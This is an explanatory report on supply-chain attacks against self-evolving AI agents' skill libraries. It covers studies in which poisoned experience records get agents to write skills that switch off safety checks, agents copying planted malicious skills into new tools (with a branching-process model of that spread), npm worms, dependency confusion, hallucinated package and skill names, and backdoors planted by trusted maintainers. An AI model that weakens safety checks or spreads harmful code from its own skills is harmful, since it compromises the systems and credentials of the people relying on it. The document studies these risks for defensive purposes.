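Switching off safety checks was the easiest behaviour to get into a skill in SkillClaw and by far the hardest in Trace2Skill. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how Trace2Skill handled the records. It treated them as failed runs and looked for the missing step that would have fixed each one, and weakening a check rarely looks like a fix for a spreadsheet problem. Testing one system is therefore a poor guide to which harms another will let through. Results also varied by model within SkillClaw, where GPT-5.4 wrote the behaviour into the skill in 70 of 100 trials and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in all 100.

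These rates describe only the text of the skills; Chen and colleagues did not run them to see whether an agent would carry out the behaviour. They also measured the 91.0% with SkillClaw's optional quality judge and its final check before release switched off. Those protections measure quality rather than the trustworthiness of the source, and it is unclear how much they would have helped.

### When the pipeline discards the evidence

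Both systems often dropped hostile material even though neither checked for attacks. When one record in a batch of 30 was hostile, the behaviour reached the skill in 5 of 25 trials, compared with all 25 when three were hostile. It never reached the skill when one record in 100 was hostile, but Chen and colleagues ran only five trials at that ratio. Three weaker versions of the attack succeeded in 11, 8 and 0 of 25 trials.

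To filter out accidents, Trace2Skill's merging step keeps lessons that recur across records and discards those that seem specific to one. This works well only if the records are independent. If each honest record had a 1 in 20 chance of teaching a particular false lesson, the chance of three independent records all teaching it would be 1 in 8,000. But three agents that read the same outdated web page would all record the same error, and one attacker can supply all three records. Some proposed defences therefore require several separate sources before a system stores a lesson.

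Other studies show that different attacks can cause the same problem. *EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) caused three self-evolving agents, including Voyager, to form harmful skills. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a harmful skill can form even when every record used to create it shows a task done correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the attacks from SkillJack and from Chen and colleagues, trying each one nine times on Trace2Skill and nine times on AutoSkill. Of the 36 attempts, the systems rejected 24, kept part of the behaviour in 9, and stored all of it in 3. Trace2Skill rejected all nine attempts at Chen and colleagues' attack, which had succeeded 61.5% of the time in their own tests.

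The repeat does not settle this large disagreement, because it had only nine attempts per combination and Zhang and colleagues were making the case for their own attack. In the same paper's main experiments, the two older attacks did much better, succeeding on Trace2Skill about 11% to 94% of the time, depending on the task. The studies also measured success differently, since Chen and colleagues checked whether the behaviour appeared in the skill's text and the main experiments in *SkillPoison* measured its effect on later answers. Together, the studies show that poisoning through experience is possible in several systems, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it would work against a deployed one.

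All these success rates also assume that the hostile records have already reached the system. Ying and colleagues and Chen and colleagues put theirs directly into the material that the systems learned from. An attacker who controlled only a web page would first need an agent to visit it and act on it during a task, which would lower the chance of success. But an attack may become more effective over time, because agents that follow a harmful skill will produce new records showing the same behaviour, which the system could mistake for independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility, but they stopped after one round of learning and did not test it.

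## How a bad tool is copied into new tools

A harmful tool is much harder to remove once copies of it exist under other names. Package registries have had this problem with *worms*, malicious programs that spread between packages without further work by the attacker. Harmful code can spread more simply in a skill library, because an agent often uses old skills as examples when it writes new ones.

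### Shai-Hulud

A package worm can spread because many people who install packages also publish their own. When a programmer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for credentials, such as the token that lets the programmer publish to npm. It then uses those credentials to publish new versions of the programmer's packages that contain the worm. Anyone who installs one of these versions can spread the worm further.

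The worm Shai-Hulud infected its first npm package on 14 September 2025, according to a timeline from the security company UpGuard. A few weeks earlier, attackers had put credential-stealing malware into a tool with up to six million weekly downloads, but that malware could not spread by itself. Shai-Hulud spread by itself to more than 500 packages within nine days, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA advised developers to pin their npm packages to safe releases from before 16 September, which keeps new infected versions out, and to replace all their credentials immediately, which stops the worm from publishing more.

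More waves followed. According to BeyondMachines, one in November 2025 used over 350 maintainers' accounts and infected between 492 and 1,000 packages, depending on the count. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages on 11 May 2026. The worm's source code became public the next day, and other attackers soon began making their own variants.

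### ChainDrop

ChainDrop, one of these variants, hit npm on 4 August 2026. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm Package Hijacked in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that it was based heavily on the published code. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reconstructed the day from public records. The attacker had taken over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with more than 150 million downloads a week. At 09:35 UTC, the project's own release process published an infected version. The attacker did the same to ten related packages within the hour, and by 13:20 the worm had spread by itself to 433 others.

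Someone publicly reported the worm at 10:17. npm began withdrawing infected versions at 10:39 and had restored a safe version of keyv by about 11:15, but the worm kept publishing for another two hours with credentials it had already stolen. The infected packages still worked because the worm added files without changing the original code, so a test of whether a package did its job would not have caught the infection.

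Reports of ChainDrop's size differ widely. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported more than 430 packages, while TechRadar's headline was *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Corgea (2026), a security company, collected counts from several other firms, including SafeDep and Aikido. Endor Labs (2026) published a lower count and Integrity360 a slightly higher one.

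| Count | Packages | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs | 384 | 1,136 |
| Aikido, according to Corgea | 444 | 1,381 |
| Aikido, according to TechRadar | 868 | 1,381 |
| Likhith | 444 | 2,212 |
| SafeDep, according to Corgea | 444 | 2,234 |
| Integrity360 | 452 | 2,251 |

Most of the confusion over the counts comes from mixing up packages and versions. The worm republished dozens of old versions of some packages, so the 433 packages it reached by itself account for 2,201 infected versions, an average of about five each. TechRadar's figure of 1,300 counts versions, and CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory, correctly labels it that way. The figure of 868 packages matches no other count and is probably a mistake or an early number that Aikido later corrected.

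Corgea attributes the remaining differences partly to timing, since the worm was adding versions while npm was removing them. Timing can't explain all of them, because Endor Labs and Likhith updated their lists within ten minutes of each other. Endor Labs listed only versions it had verified and called its total a minimum. The best estimate is therefore about 450 packages and at least 2,200 versions.

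Unit 42 (2026) detected the worm running in 10 separate environments and found 453 public GitHub repositories, under five accounts, that matched the way it stores stolen data. None of these numbers measures how many people the worm harmed.

ChainDrop also targeted programmers who work with AI. According to Microsoft, it could use stolen GitHub credentials to add files to a project's settings for Claude Code and the editor VS Code, so that opening the project could start the worm again. In the sample that Unit 42 examined, only the VS Code route worked. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes the same cycle of theft and republishing in the earlier waves, ChainDrop and the Tensorlake compromise.

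### Copying without stolen credentials

Harmful code can spread within a self-evolving agent's library without stolen credentials, because the agent already has permission to write there. A package worm, by contrast, needs new credentials whenever it moves to another publisher's packages.

Suppose a library contains a harmful skill for running tests, and a new task calls for a tool that checks configuration files. The system retrieves the five most similar skills, including the harmful one, as examples. The agent models its new tool on the harmful skill, keeps the harmful part because it looks like routine setup code, and saves the result as `check_config`. The library now has two harmful skills, even though the agent never ran the first one.

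In *EVOMAL*, Wu and colleagues call this *self-poisoning* and measure how often it happens. They put eight harmful skills into a library with 232 ordinary ones and gave the agent 153 software tasks taken from problem reports on GitHub. For each task, the agent saw the five most similar skills and wrote a new reusable tool. It could read the stored skills but not run them, so any harmful code in a new tool had to come from copying. The harmful skills also contained material that encouraged copying. As a control, Wu and colleagues removed both this material and the harmful code.

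| Model | Tasks that produced a harmful skill | Same measure in the control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 13.7% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 0.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 2.0% |

Almost all of the harmful skills also ran during the task and contacted the server that stood in for the attacker's. This is stronger evidence than that from the studies of poisoned experience by Ying and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, which mostly examined the skills without running them.

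The rate for each model is the product of two others:

share of tasks with a harmful copy = share with a planted skill in view × chance of copying it.

A planted skill was in view in 78.4% of cases for every model, because retrieval did not depend on the model. When one was in view, the chance of copying it ranged from 25.9% for GPT-OSS to 53.3% for DeepSeek. Multiplying these rates by 78.4% gives the 20.3% and 41.8% in the table. Larger models were not safer, as DeepSeek was by far the largest of the six and copied the most.

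The copying rate also depended on the type of task. On the same set of tasks, DeepSeek's rate ranged from 84% for problems in pytest, a testing tool, to zero for problems in SymPy, a mathematics library, because the planted skills resembled testing tools. On a harder set of 114 tasks, DeepSeek's rate fell to 24.6% while MiniMax's rose to 30.7%, so a ranking of models by risk may not hold for different tasks. The agent program made less difference. DeepSeek copied at similar rates in Claude Code and OpenHands.

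Wu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek with harmful code but without the material that encouraged copying, and counted harmful new skills in 11.1% of tasks. They conclude that the weakness comes from how agents ordinarily write skills. This is hard to accept because DeepSeek scored 13.7% in the control, where the library contained no harmful code. The count relied on matching features of the code, and harmless code evidently shared some of them, so the 11.1% could consist entirely of false matches. The main results don't have this problem, since all six models scored at least 18 percentage points above their controls.

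### After the original is gone

The usual response to a malicious package is to take it down. Wu and colleagues tested whether this would work for skills by running the 153 tasks in repeated rounds. After each round, they replaced half of the library's entries, not counting the eight planted skills, with a random selection of the agent's new skills. They removed the planted skills after the starting round and continued for five more rounds.

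Three of the six models stayed affected after the planted skills were removed from the library. Qwen's rate roughly doubled to 68%, slightly above the 66.7% it reached when the skills stayed, so removing them did not help. Gemma's rate rose by about five percentage points to 29.4%, and Devstral's stayed roughly level. GPT-OSS's rate fell by half over the five rounds, while DeepSeek's and MiniMax's dropped almost to their control levels or lower.

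DeepSeek recovered, even though it had copied the planted skills most often, because it wrote tools for specific tasks. MiniMax did the same, and in 765 later tasks per model the system never retrieved either model's harmful copies. Qwen and Gemma tended to write general helper tools, which the system kept retrieving for unrelated tasks. People generally want agents to write broadly useful tools, but agents that do so may also be more likely to spread bad ones.

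Agent-written copies of a bad tool are harder to find than infected packages. Corgea notes that ChainDrop's main malware file was byte-for-byte identical in the early and later packages, so responders could search for a single hash. Agent-written copies have new names and different code around the harmful part, and the scanners that Wu and colleagues tried did not reliably distinguish them from ordinary skills. A log of which skills the agent had in view each time it wrote a new one would at least give investigators a list of possible copies to check.

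### A model of the spread

Wu and colleagues describe the spread with a *branching process*, a type of model that epidemiologists use to study whether an infection grows or dies out. Each harmful skill in the library produces some number of harmful copies in the next round. The average number is

ρ = c · q · φ,

where

- c is the chance that the agent copies the harmful part when it sees the skill,
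- q is the average number of times per round that the system retrieves the skill,
- φ is the share of new copies that survive into the next round's library.

If the library starts with Z₀ harmful skills, the expected number after t rounds is Z₀ρᵗ. This expected number grows if ρ is above 1 and shrinks if ρ is below 1.

In an invented example, c = 0.6, q = 2.5 and φ = 0.9. The agent sees each harmful skill 2.5 times per round and makes 1.5 copies on average, of which 1.35 survive, so ρ is 1.35. After five rounds, ten harmful skills become 10 × 1.35⁵, or about 45. If the operator halves q, ρ falls to 0.675 and the ten skills fall to about 1.4 over the same five rounds.

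The fall to 1.4 depends on each skill leaving the library once its copies arrive, because a branching process counts only the newest generation. In a library that keeps everything, the ten originals would still be there, and lowering ρ would only slow the growth. The operator has to remove old harmful skills as well as limit new copies.

The model does help to compare ways of containing an outbreak, and it suggests that a mediocre check in every round can do more than a very good one-time clean-up. In the example, an operator needs to cut any one of the three factors by more than 26% to bring ρ below 1. A check that removed 30% of the new harmful copies in every round would be enough, lowering φ to 0.63 and ρ to 0.945. A single clean-up that removed nine of the ten skills would leave ρ at 1.35, so the remaining skill would, on average, multiply back to ten in about eight rounds.

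Chance matters while the numbers are small. If the number of surviving copies per skill follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting independent events, the probability η that the descendants of one skill eventually die out is the smallest solution of

η = e^(1.35(η − 1)),

which is about 0.53. A single harmful skill would disappear without any intervention slightly more than half the time. With ten skills, all ten lines would have to die out, and the probability of that is 0.53¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Early detection is worth a lot for this reason, even before the operator has a way to lower ρ.

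Each factor can be targeted with a different kind of control. Wu and colleagues propose an instruction against copying, which lowers c, and a quarantine for new skills, which takes q close to zero. Their other experiments show that the size of the library can also affect the spread. When they cut the number of ordinary skills from 232 to 64, DeepSeek's rate of harmful copying in a single round rose from 41.8% to 60.1%, because the planted skills had less competition for the five places. They recommend keeping the library large and well curated. But Li's survey found that agents can get worse at choosing skills from a large flat list, so this protection may make the agent less useful.

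Replacing skills faster made the problem worse, because the replacements came from the agent's own recent work and brought in more harmful copies. With the planted skills left in place, DeepSeek's rate did not grow when a quarter of the library changed each round. It levelled off at about 53% when half changed, and reached 60.1% and was still rising when three quarters changed.

### Where the model failed

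To test the branching model, Wu and colleagues estimated c, q and φ from the starting round, before they removed the planted skills, and compared the predicted ρ with the growth in later rounds. The growth column shows the average factor by which the share of tasks producing a harmful skill changed each round.

| Model | Predicted ρ | Observed growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.33 | 1.145 |
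| Devstral-Small-2 | 6.55 | 0.983 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.457 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.44 | 1.035 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.78 | 0.496 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 0.871 |

The model predicted growth in all six cases, but four shrank. It was furthest off for DeepSeek, where it predicted more than fivefold growth per round and the observed change was a fall of more than half.

Part of the gap between predicted and observed growth arises because the prediction is for the number of harmful skills, while the observed figure is a share of tasks, which can't exceed 100%. Qwen started at about 35%, so its share could not have grown by an average factor of more than about 1.24 per round, however fast the skills multiplied. This ceiling explains why the predictions look so large, but not why observed growth fell below 1 for four of the models.

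Wu and colleagues blame their estimate of q, which they made by adding one harmful copy at a time to the original library and counting how often the system retrieved it. In the real rounds, many new skills competed for the same five places. DeepSeek's copies suited a narrow range of tasks, so they competed mostly with one another and with similar skills. Added alone, each would have been retrieved about 12 times per round, but none was retrieved from the full library. Wu and colleagues have not tested which skills displaced them.

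For the four models whose harmful copies kept turning up, the agent copied those copies at least as readily as it had copied the planted skills. Qwen's chance of copying rose from 44% for the planted skills to 63% for its own copies. Nobody has explained why a model would prefer to copy its own work, but this preference means that estimates based on the original attack may be too low.

The formula is therefore more useful for deciding what to change than for predicting an outbreak. Operators can get a realistic value of q by measuring it from the live library's retrieval logs and repeating the measurement as the library changes.

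### How close this is to a real outbreak

All of these results come from a sandbox, where the harmful code found only fake credentials and could contact only a server on the same machine. The planted skills were in the library from the start, so the rates don't account for the chance that a registry or an operator would have rejected them.

The setup probably also encouraged copying. The agent had to write a new tool for every task, whereas a deployed agent would often reuse or patch an existing one. The main set included only tasks whose descriptions mentioned software tools. When Wu and colleagues ran DeepSeek on all 500 tasks in the collection, its rate fell from 41.8% to 25.8%, which is still high.

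The study also covers only skills made of executable code, not the folders of written instructions, such as SKILL.md, that many deployed agents now use. An agent could copy a bad instruction from one of these folders into another, but c and q might be quite different.

Wu and colleagues describe no case of self-poisoning outside their experiments. Microsoft, Unit 42 and Wiz describe ChainDrop as a worm that spread through stolen credentials and planted settings files. Their analyses contain no sign that agents were rewriting it into new skills.

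## How an agent picks the wrong tool by name or description

An attacker can get an agent to run harmful code without changing any tool the agent already has. Publishing a new tool and waiting for the agent to install it by mistake may be enough. Agents usually look for tools by name or description, and neither shows who made the tool.

### Dependency confusion

In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan explained how he had run his own code inside the networks of dozens of companies. Many companies keep private packages in their own registry and use them alongside public ones. Birsan published packages on the public registries under the same names as some of these private packages, and the companies' build tools, which fetch and assemble a program's components, installed his instead.

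The flaw was in how the tools chose between two packages with the same name. A program usually lists its dependencies by name and version without specifying a registry, so both copies matched. With one setting, Python's installer pip searched the public and private registries together and installed the copy with the highest version number, as Simon Willison's Weblog (2021) noted in a summary of Birsan's post. Publishers choose their own version numbers, so an outsider could always publish a copy with a higher one.

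Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) reported that the attack affected 35 large technology firms in quite different businesses, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Tesla and Uber. Birsan earned more than $130,000 in rewards for reporting the problem.

In *typosquatting*, an older attack, someone registers a package name one or two characters different from a popular one and waits for a programmer to make that typo. Birsan pointed out in an interview carried by Node Weekly that dependency confusion doesn't need a typing mistake. The build tool requests the right name and still gets the wrong package.

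Package managers and registries responded within days, mostly with advice and new settings. In *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021), GitHub told companies to put their internal packages in a *scope*, a prefix such as `@mycompany` under which only the owner can publish. It also told them to direct all requests for the scope to their private registry and to claim the scope on the public one, so that a badly configured build would stop with an error instead of downloading a stranger's package. GitHub also warned against private registries that merge their listings with public ones, or that start serving a public package of the same name after the company removes its own.

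Microsoft changed Azure Artifacts, its service for hosting private packages, to block all public versions of a package by default once a company had an internal version of it. Commenters described the resulting disruption under the announcement, *Changes to Azure Artifacts Upstream Behavior* (Omokoh, 2021). One user had spent an hour on failing builds. A Microsoft employee could no longer get new versions of many public packages because an internal source held old copies of them. Omokoh replied that Microsoft had chosen security over avoiding disruption, but administrators could switch the protection off.

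Companies had to fix their set-ups one repository or build at a time, according to CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks. Attackers evidently still expect to find unfixed set-ups. On 28 and 29 May 2026, a single operator used three npm accounts to publish 45 malicious packages, according to Microsoft (2026). The packages used nine scopes that matched companies' internal ones, and they collected information about any computer that installed them.

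### Package names that models invent

A language model can recommend a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name, anyone who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*.

A wrong package name is easiest to miss when an attacker has registered it, because the attacker's package installs successfully and the agent carries on. When nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the agent looks for another package.

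The main measurement comes from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts came from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from installation commands in the output and from each model's answers about which packages its code and the original task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from January 2024 lists of PyPI and npm packages.

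Spracklen and colleagues collected 2.23 million package recommendations from 16 language models and found that 19.7% were for packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models and 21.7% for the 13 open ones. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%. An attacker has to register a name before the victim's model suggests it, so the recurring names are the useful ones.

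Spracklen and colleagues chose these models, which include GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, from a ranking in January 2024, so they are now very old. People still cite the 19.7% figure, but it mostly reflects small open models that few would now choose for an agent.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries.

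| Model | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

The best rate had barely changed since the older study, in which GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.59% of packages. The improvement was among open models, with DeepSeek's rate now close to those of the commercial models. The comparison is only approximate because Churilov took names from the code itself instead of asking the models to list packages. The count also depends on the method. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, mainly because they counted some correct import statements as invented packages.

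All five models invented the same 104 names, so one registration could reach users of several companies' models. Of these names, 54 were one character away from the name of a real package, so a typosquatter might already have registered names like these without having language models in mind.

So far, though, few people seem to register these invented names. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months, and at least one of the 25 had carried malware. Churilov had also accidentally published the list of shared names, which made it possible to test whether publicity attracted attackers. Someone registered one of the 104 exposed names, about the same rate as for the unexposed names, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

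If 4% of package mentions use invented names, and someone has since registered 1% of those names, then about one mention in 2,500 would point to a registered package with an invented name. Most of those packages may be harmless. But an attacker who registered the most frequently suggested names would be reached more often than this average implies, and agents mention packages very often. However, Churilov's models answered each prompt without looking anything up, and an agent that can search the registry would probably invent fewer names.

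A search helps only if the agent checks what the package does and who publishes it, because a wrong name can belong to a real package. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package called `tabula`, but it formats text tables and was last released in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names suggested by small models running on users' own computers already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

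There is less evidence of actual attacks. Loupia (2026) reported in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that attackers had published almost 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours, using the kind of plausible names that models invent. Such names can fool people too, so they don't show on their own that the attackers were relying on AI hallucinations.

The case of `react-codeshift` is clearer, although no attacker was involved. A model apparently merged the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. According to Aikido, a security company, the merged name first appeared in a batch of 47 skills that a language model had written. People copied, adapted and translated the skills without checking the name. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen registered it on 14 January 2026 to keep attackers out.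 By then, 237 GitHub repositories referred to it. His empty package was then downloaded, in some cases by agents following the skills' instructions.

An invented name in a skill can also outlast the model that generated it, because an agent may still follow the skill after moving to a better model.

### Invented skills

Models also invent the names of skills. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that agents recommended some of these names in up to 7.8 of 10 attempts, and that models from different companies invented the same ones. In one experiment with seven set-ups, the 500 most common names accounted for 57% of all recommendations of nonexistent skills. About 15% of the distinct names matched the names of packages on PyPI or npm, so models may sometimes confuse packages with skills.

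As a test, the researchers published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code had repeatedly invented. When they repeated the original request, Claude Code recommended the skill. It would presumably have recommended the name even if the skill didn't exist, but publishing the skill made it possible to install.

Skills are easier to confuse than packages. *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, a catalogue of attacks, points out that skill names have no namespaces, so one skill can pass for another. On npm, `@mycompany/deploy` and `@stranger/deploy` are different packages. If both were skills, each SKILL.md file would give the name `deploy`, and the agent would need some other rule to choose between them.

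### Two lookup rules

Suppose a company called Acme has an internal skill named `acme-payroll-export`, and its agents can get skills from three places: the agent's own folder, Acme's private store and a public registry. An agent could take the newest match from any source, or it could prefer local copies by searching its own folder first, then Acme's store, then the public registry.

| Available copies | Newest match from any source | Local copy wins |
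|---|---|---|
| Acme's version 1.4 | Acme's 1.4 | Acme's 1.4 |
| Acme's version 1.4; a stranger's version 99.0 | The stranger's 99.0 | Acme's 1.4 |
| A stranger's version 99.0, after Acme has withdrawn its own | The stranger's 99.0 | The stranger's 99.0 |
| The agent's own altered copy, version 1.3; Acme's version 1.4, which fixes a security flaw | Acme's 1.4 | The agent's 1.3 |

The second row is Birsan's attack, which the local rule stops. Searching the private source first is already common for packages, according to SLSA (2024), a supply-chain security project. But the local rule doesn't protect Acme once its copy is gone, because the search then continues to the public registry. GitHub warned about this fallback. A safer rule would return an error whenever a name that belongs to Acme is missing from Acme's store.

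The problem in the last row matters more for agents than for ordinary package managers. People trust a local copy because they assume someone in the organisation put it there deliberately. In a self-evolving agent's folder, the local copy may be something the agent wrote itself after reading a forum. The rule keeps outsiders' skills from replacing Acme's, but it still lets the agent replace them with faulty skills of its own.

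Hermes Agent follows a version of the local rule. Nous Research documents the order of precedence as follows:

1. skills in the current project's repository
2. the user's local skills
3. an optional separate folder for skills that the agent creates
4. external folders, such as one that a team shares.

If two of these places contain a skill with the same name, Hermes uses the one that comes first, hides the other everywhere and logs a warning. Public registries are not on the list, so a stranger's published skill can't take precedence unless a person or an agent installs it first.

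Hermes is stricter about duplicates within one folder. If two different skills there have the same name, it returns an error listing the full path of each instead of choosing one. A scheduled job that uses the short name will fail the same way. This is inconvenient, but the user finds out about the conflict before the wrong skill runs.

There is no such error when skills in different folders share a name, so a local skill can hide one that a team has reviewed. Suppose a team keeps a `deploy` skill in its shared folder and Hermes, after a difficult task, saves its own skill as `deploy` in the local folder. Hermes then uses the local version for that user. The documentation describes this as normal behaviour, and it is useful for customising a shared skill. But the only sign of an accidental replacement may be a line in the log.

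Project skills can override both. The user must first mark the repository as trusted, but that trust also covers skills that other people add later. Hermes scans new and changed project skills and withholds any it flags as dangerous. A skill that passes the scan can still replace a better one with the same name.

### Choosing by description

Precedence rules apply only when two skills have the same name. An agent looking for a way to export payroll data may never use a name at all. It compares the task with the descriptions of the available skills, and in systems that rank by embeddings the winner is

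s* = the skill s in L with the highest sim(x, d(s)),

where x is the task, L is the library, d(s) is the description of skill s, and sim measures how similar the two texts are. The formula has no term for the author, the source or the review history. If Acme's skill scores 0.81 and a stranger's scores 0.83, the stranger's skill comes first, even though the difference may reflect nothing more than a choice of words.

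Attack studies have found that a tool's name or description can sway an agent's selection. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), agents installing skills from ClawHub used either a name they had produced themselves or the top search result, and never left the choice to the user.

Preferring the local copy when names match doesn't help here, because the stranger's skill can have any name. An operator could add a rule that ranks reviewed skills above unreviewed ones, or one that lets the agent search outside sources only if nothing in the reviewed library is a close enough match. Either rule would sometimes make the agent use a worse skill or miss a good one.

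### What the controls leave open

Namespaces separate tools that would otherwise share a name, and they block some slopsquatting. Four of the 104 names in Churilov's list were in a scope that belongs to the organisation behind Ember, a web framework, so no outsider could register them. But a namespace protects an organisation only if the organisation has claimed it. The attacker in May 2026 could publish under nine companies' internal scopes because nobody had claimed those scopes on the public registry. A model can also invent an unclaimed namespace as easily as an unclaimed package name. For skills, the namespace also has to remain part of the name after installation. Hermes can install `openai/skills/k8s` by its full address, but the user then runs it as `k8s`.

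Binding a name to one source is the most direct defense against dependency confusion, because a higher version number elsewhere then makes no difference. npm can tie a whole scope to one registry, and Package Source Mapping in NuGet, Microsoft's package manager for .NET, ties each package to a chosen source. Binding doesn't help when the malicious code comes from the chosen source. Tying keyv to npm would not have kept out ChainDrop, which arrived through keyv's own releases. Pinning and signatures address other parts of that problem, but they can't correct a wrong choice of tool. Someone also has to maintain the bindings, and the complaints about Azure Artifacts suggest that people will switch them off if they break too many builds.

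Registries can reserve names that attackers are likely to want. npm keeps placeholders for some packages it removed as malware, and Churilov found 13 of these among the names models suggested. PyPI has a list of prohibited names, but when Churilov sent it an earlier list of shared invented names, its security team found that 41 could still be registered. The main limitation is the number of possible names. Even reserving the 500 most common invented skill names would have left 43% of the cases in the seven-set-up experiment open, and each new model may bring new names. Each skill registry would also have to reserve names separately.

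The remaining control is to show the source when someone chooses a tool. When a user clicks an install link on the Hermes website, the desktop app displays the skill's source and destination and asks for confirmation. This could stop someone from installing a skill from a stranger's repository when they expected one from OpenAI. It helps less if they don't know which source is right. An "official" label in the description may mean nothing, since each marketplace has its own rules about who can use that label.

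When an agent works overnight, nobody is there to check where a skill came from, so the model needs that information. Hermes tags project skills with `[project]` in the list the model chooses from. The other entries have a name, a description and a category. By default, skills that ship with Hermes, come from registries or were written by the agent all go into the same local folder, so even a label naming the folder would not distinguish `google-workspace` from `deploy-k8s`.

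## Trusted tools that turn harmful later

An agent can pick the right tool and still cause harm, because the tool may change after people come to trust it. In two well-documented cases from ordinary software, event-stream and XZ Utils, the attacker volunteered to help an overworked or uninterested maintainer and gained the right to publish new versions.

### event-stream

The JavaScript package event-stream helps programs process data piece by piece. In 2018 it was one of 422 npm packages belonging to the programmer Dominic Tarr. He had not released a new version for about two years, but 3,931 other packages depended on it. A stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr gave them publishing rights. The dates below come from Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018).

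| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | Someone publishes a small, harmless package called flatmap-stream |
| 4–5 September | right9ctrl updates a dependency, adds some examples and releases event-stream 3.3.5 |
| 9 September | right9ctrl makes flatmap-stream a dependency and releases event-stream 3.3.6 |
| 16 September | right9ctrl removes the dependency again and releases version 4.0.0 |
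| 5 October | A harmful version of flatmap-stream appears, and new installations of event-stream 3.3.6 fetch it |
| 29 October | The programmer Jayden Seric reports an odd warning in nodemon, a tool that uses event-stream |
| 20 November | Another user, FallingSnow, suspects an attack and reports it to the event-stream project |
| 26 November | npm removes the harmful package |

Anyone who read the changes to event-stream in September would have seen routine upkeep. The new dependency stayed harmless for 26 days after right9ctrl added it. By the time it changed, the newest version of event-stream no longer used it, so a reviewer who looked only at the current code would have missed it. Programs still on version 3.3.6 received the harmful code without any further change to event-stream.

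Running the code would have revealed little. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), it had no effect except in the development set-up of one company, the maker of the Bitcoin wallet Copay. From there it got into the finished app, where it stole the private keys of customers who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay first said that no affected version had reached the public, but later confirmed that several had.

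The attack was discovered by accident, because the harmful code used an outdated function that set off a warning in other people's programs. Seric reported the warning 24 days after the harmful release, and someone traced it to an attack 22 days later. npm removed the package on day 52, after about 8 million downloads. Tarr could not have removed it himself, because he no longer had publishing rights.

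Tarr (2018), in *statement on event-stream compromise*, answered the many people who asked why he had handed a popular package to a stranger. He had written it for fun, had long since stopped using it, and got nothing from maintaining it. Sharing publishing rights was common among npm programmers, he had done it before, and this person seemed to be offering real help. He expected that many other packages also had a nominal maintainer who had lost interest. He proposed paying maintainers or having the people who depend on a package help maintain it.

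### xz Utils

The attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems, took years to prepare. Lasse Collin maintained the tools as an unpaid hobby. Someone using the name Jia Tan became his co-maintainer and then added a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular condition is met. It would have let the attacker run commands on other people's servers without logging in. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) gives dates for most of these events.

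| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Tan sends a first, harmless change to the project's mailing list |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin accepts one of Tan's changes |
| April–June 2022 | Accounts that appear nowhere else online complain about slow progress and press Collin to appoint another maintainer |
| 30 December 2022 | Tan is by now adding changes directly, without going through Collin |
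| 18 March 2023 | Tan builds and publishes a release |
| 24 February 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.0, which contains the backdoor |
| 4 March 2024 | Users of Red Hat's Linux distributions start seeing memory errors |
| 9 March 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.1, with a new backdoor and a purported fix for the errors |
| 28 March 2024 | The programmer Andres Freund privately reports the backdoor, and announces it publicly the next day |

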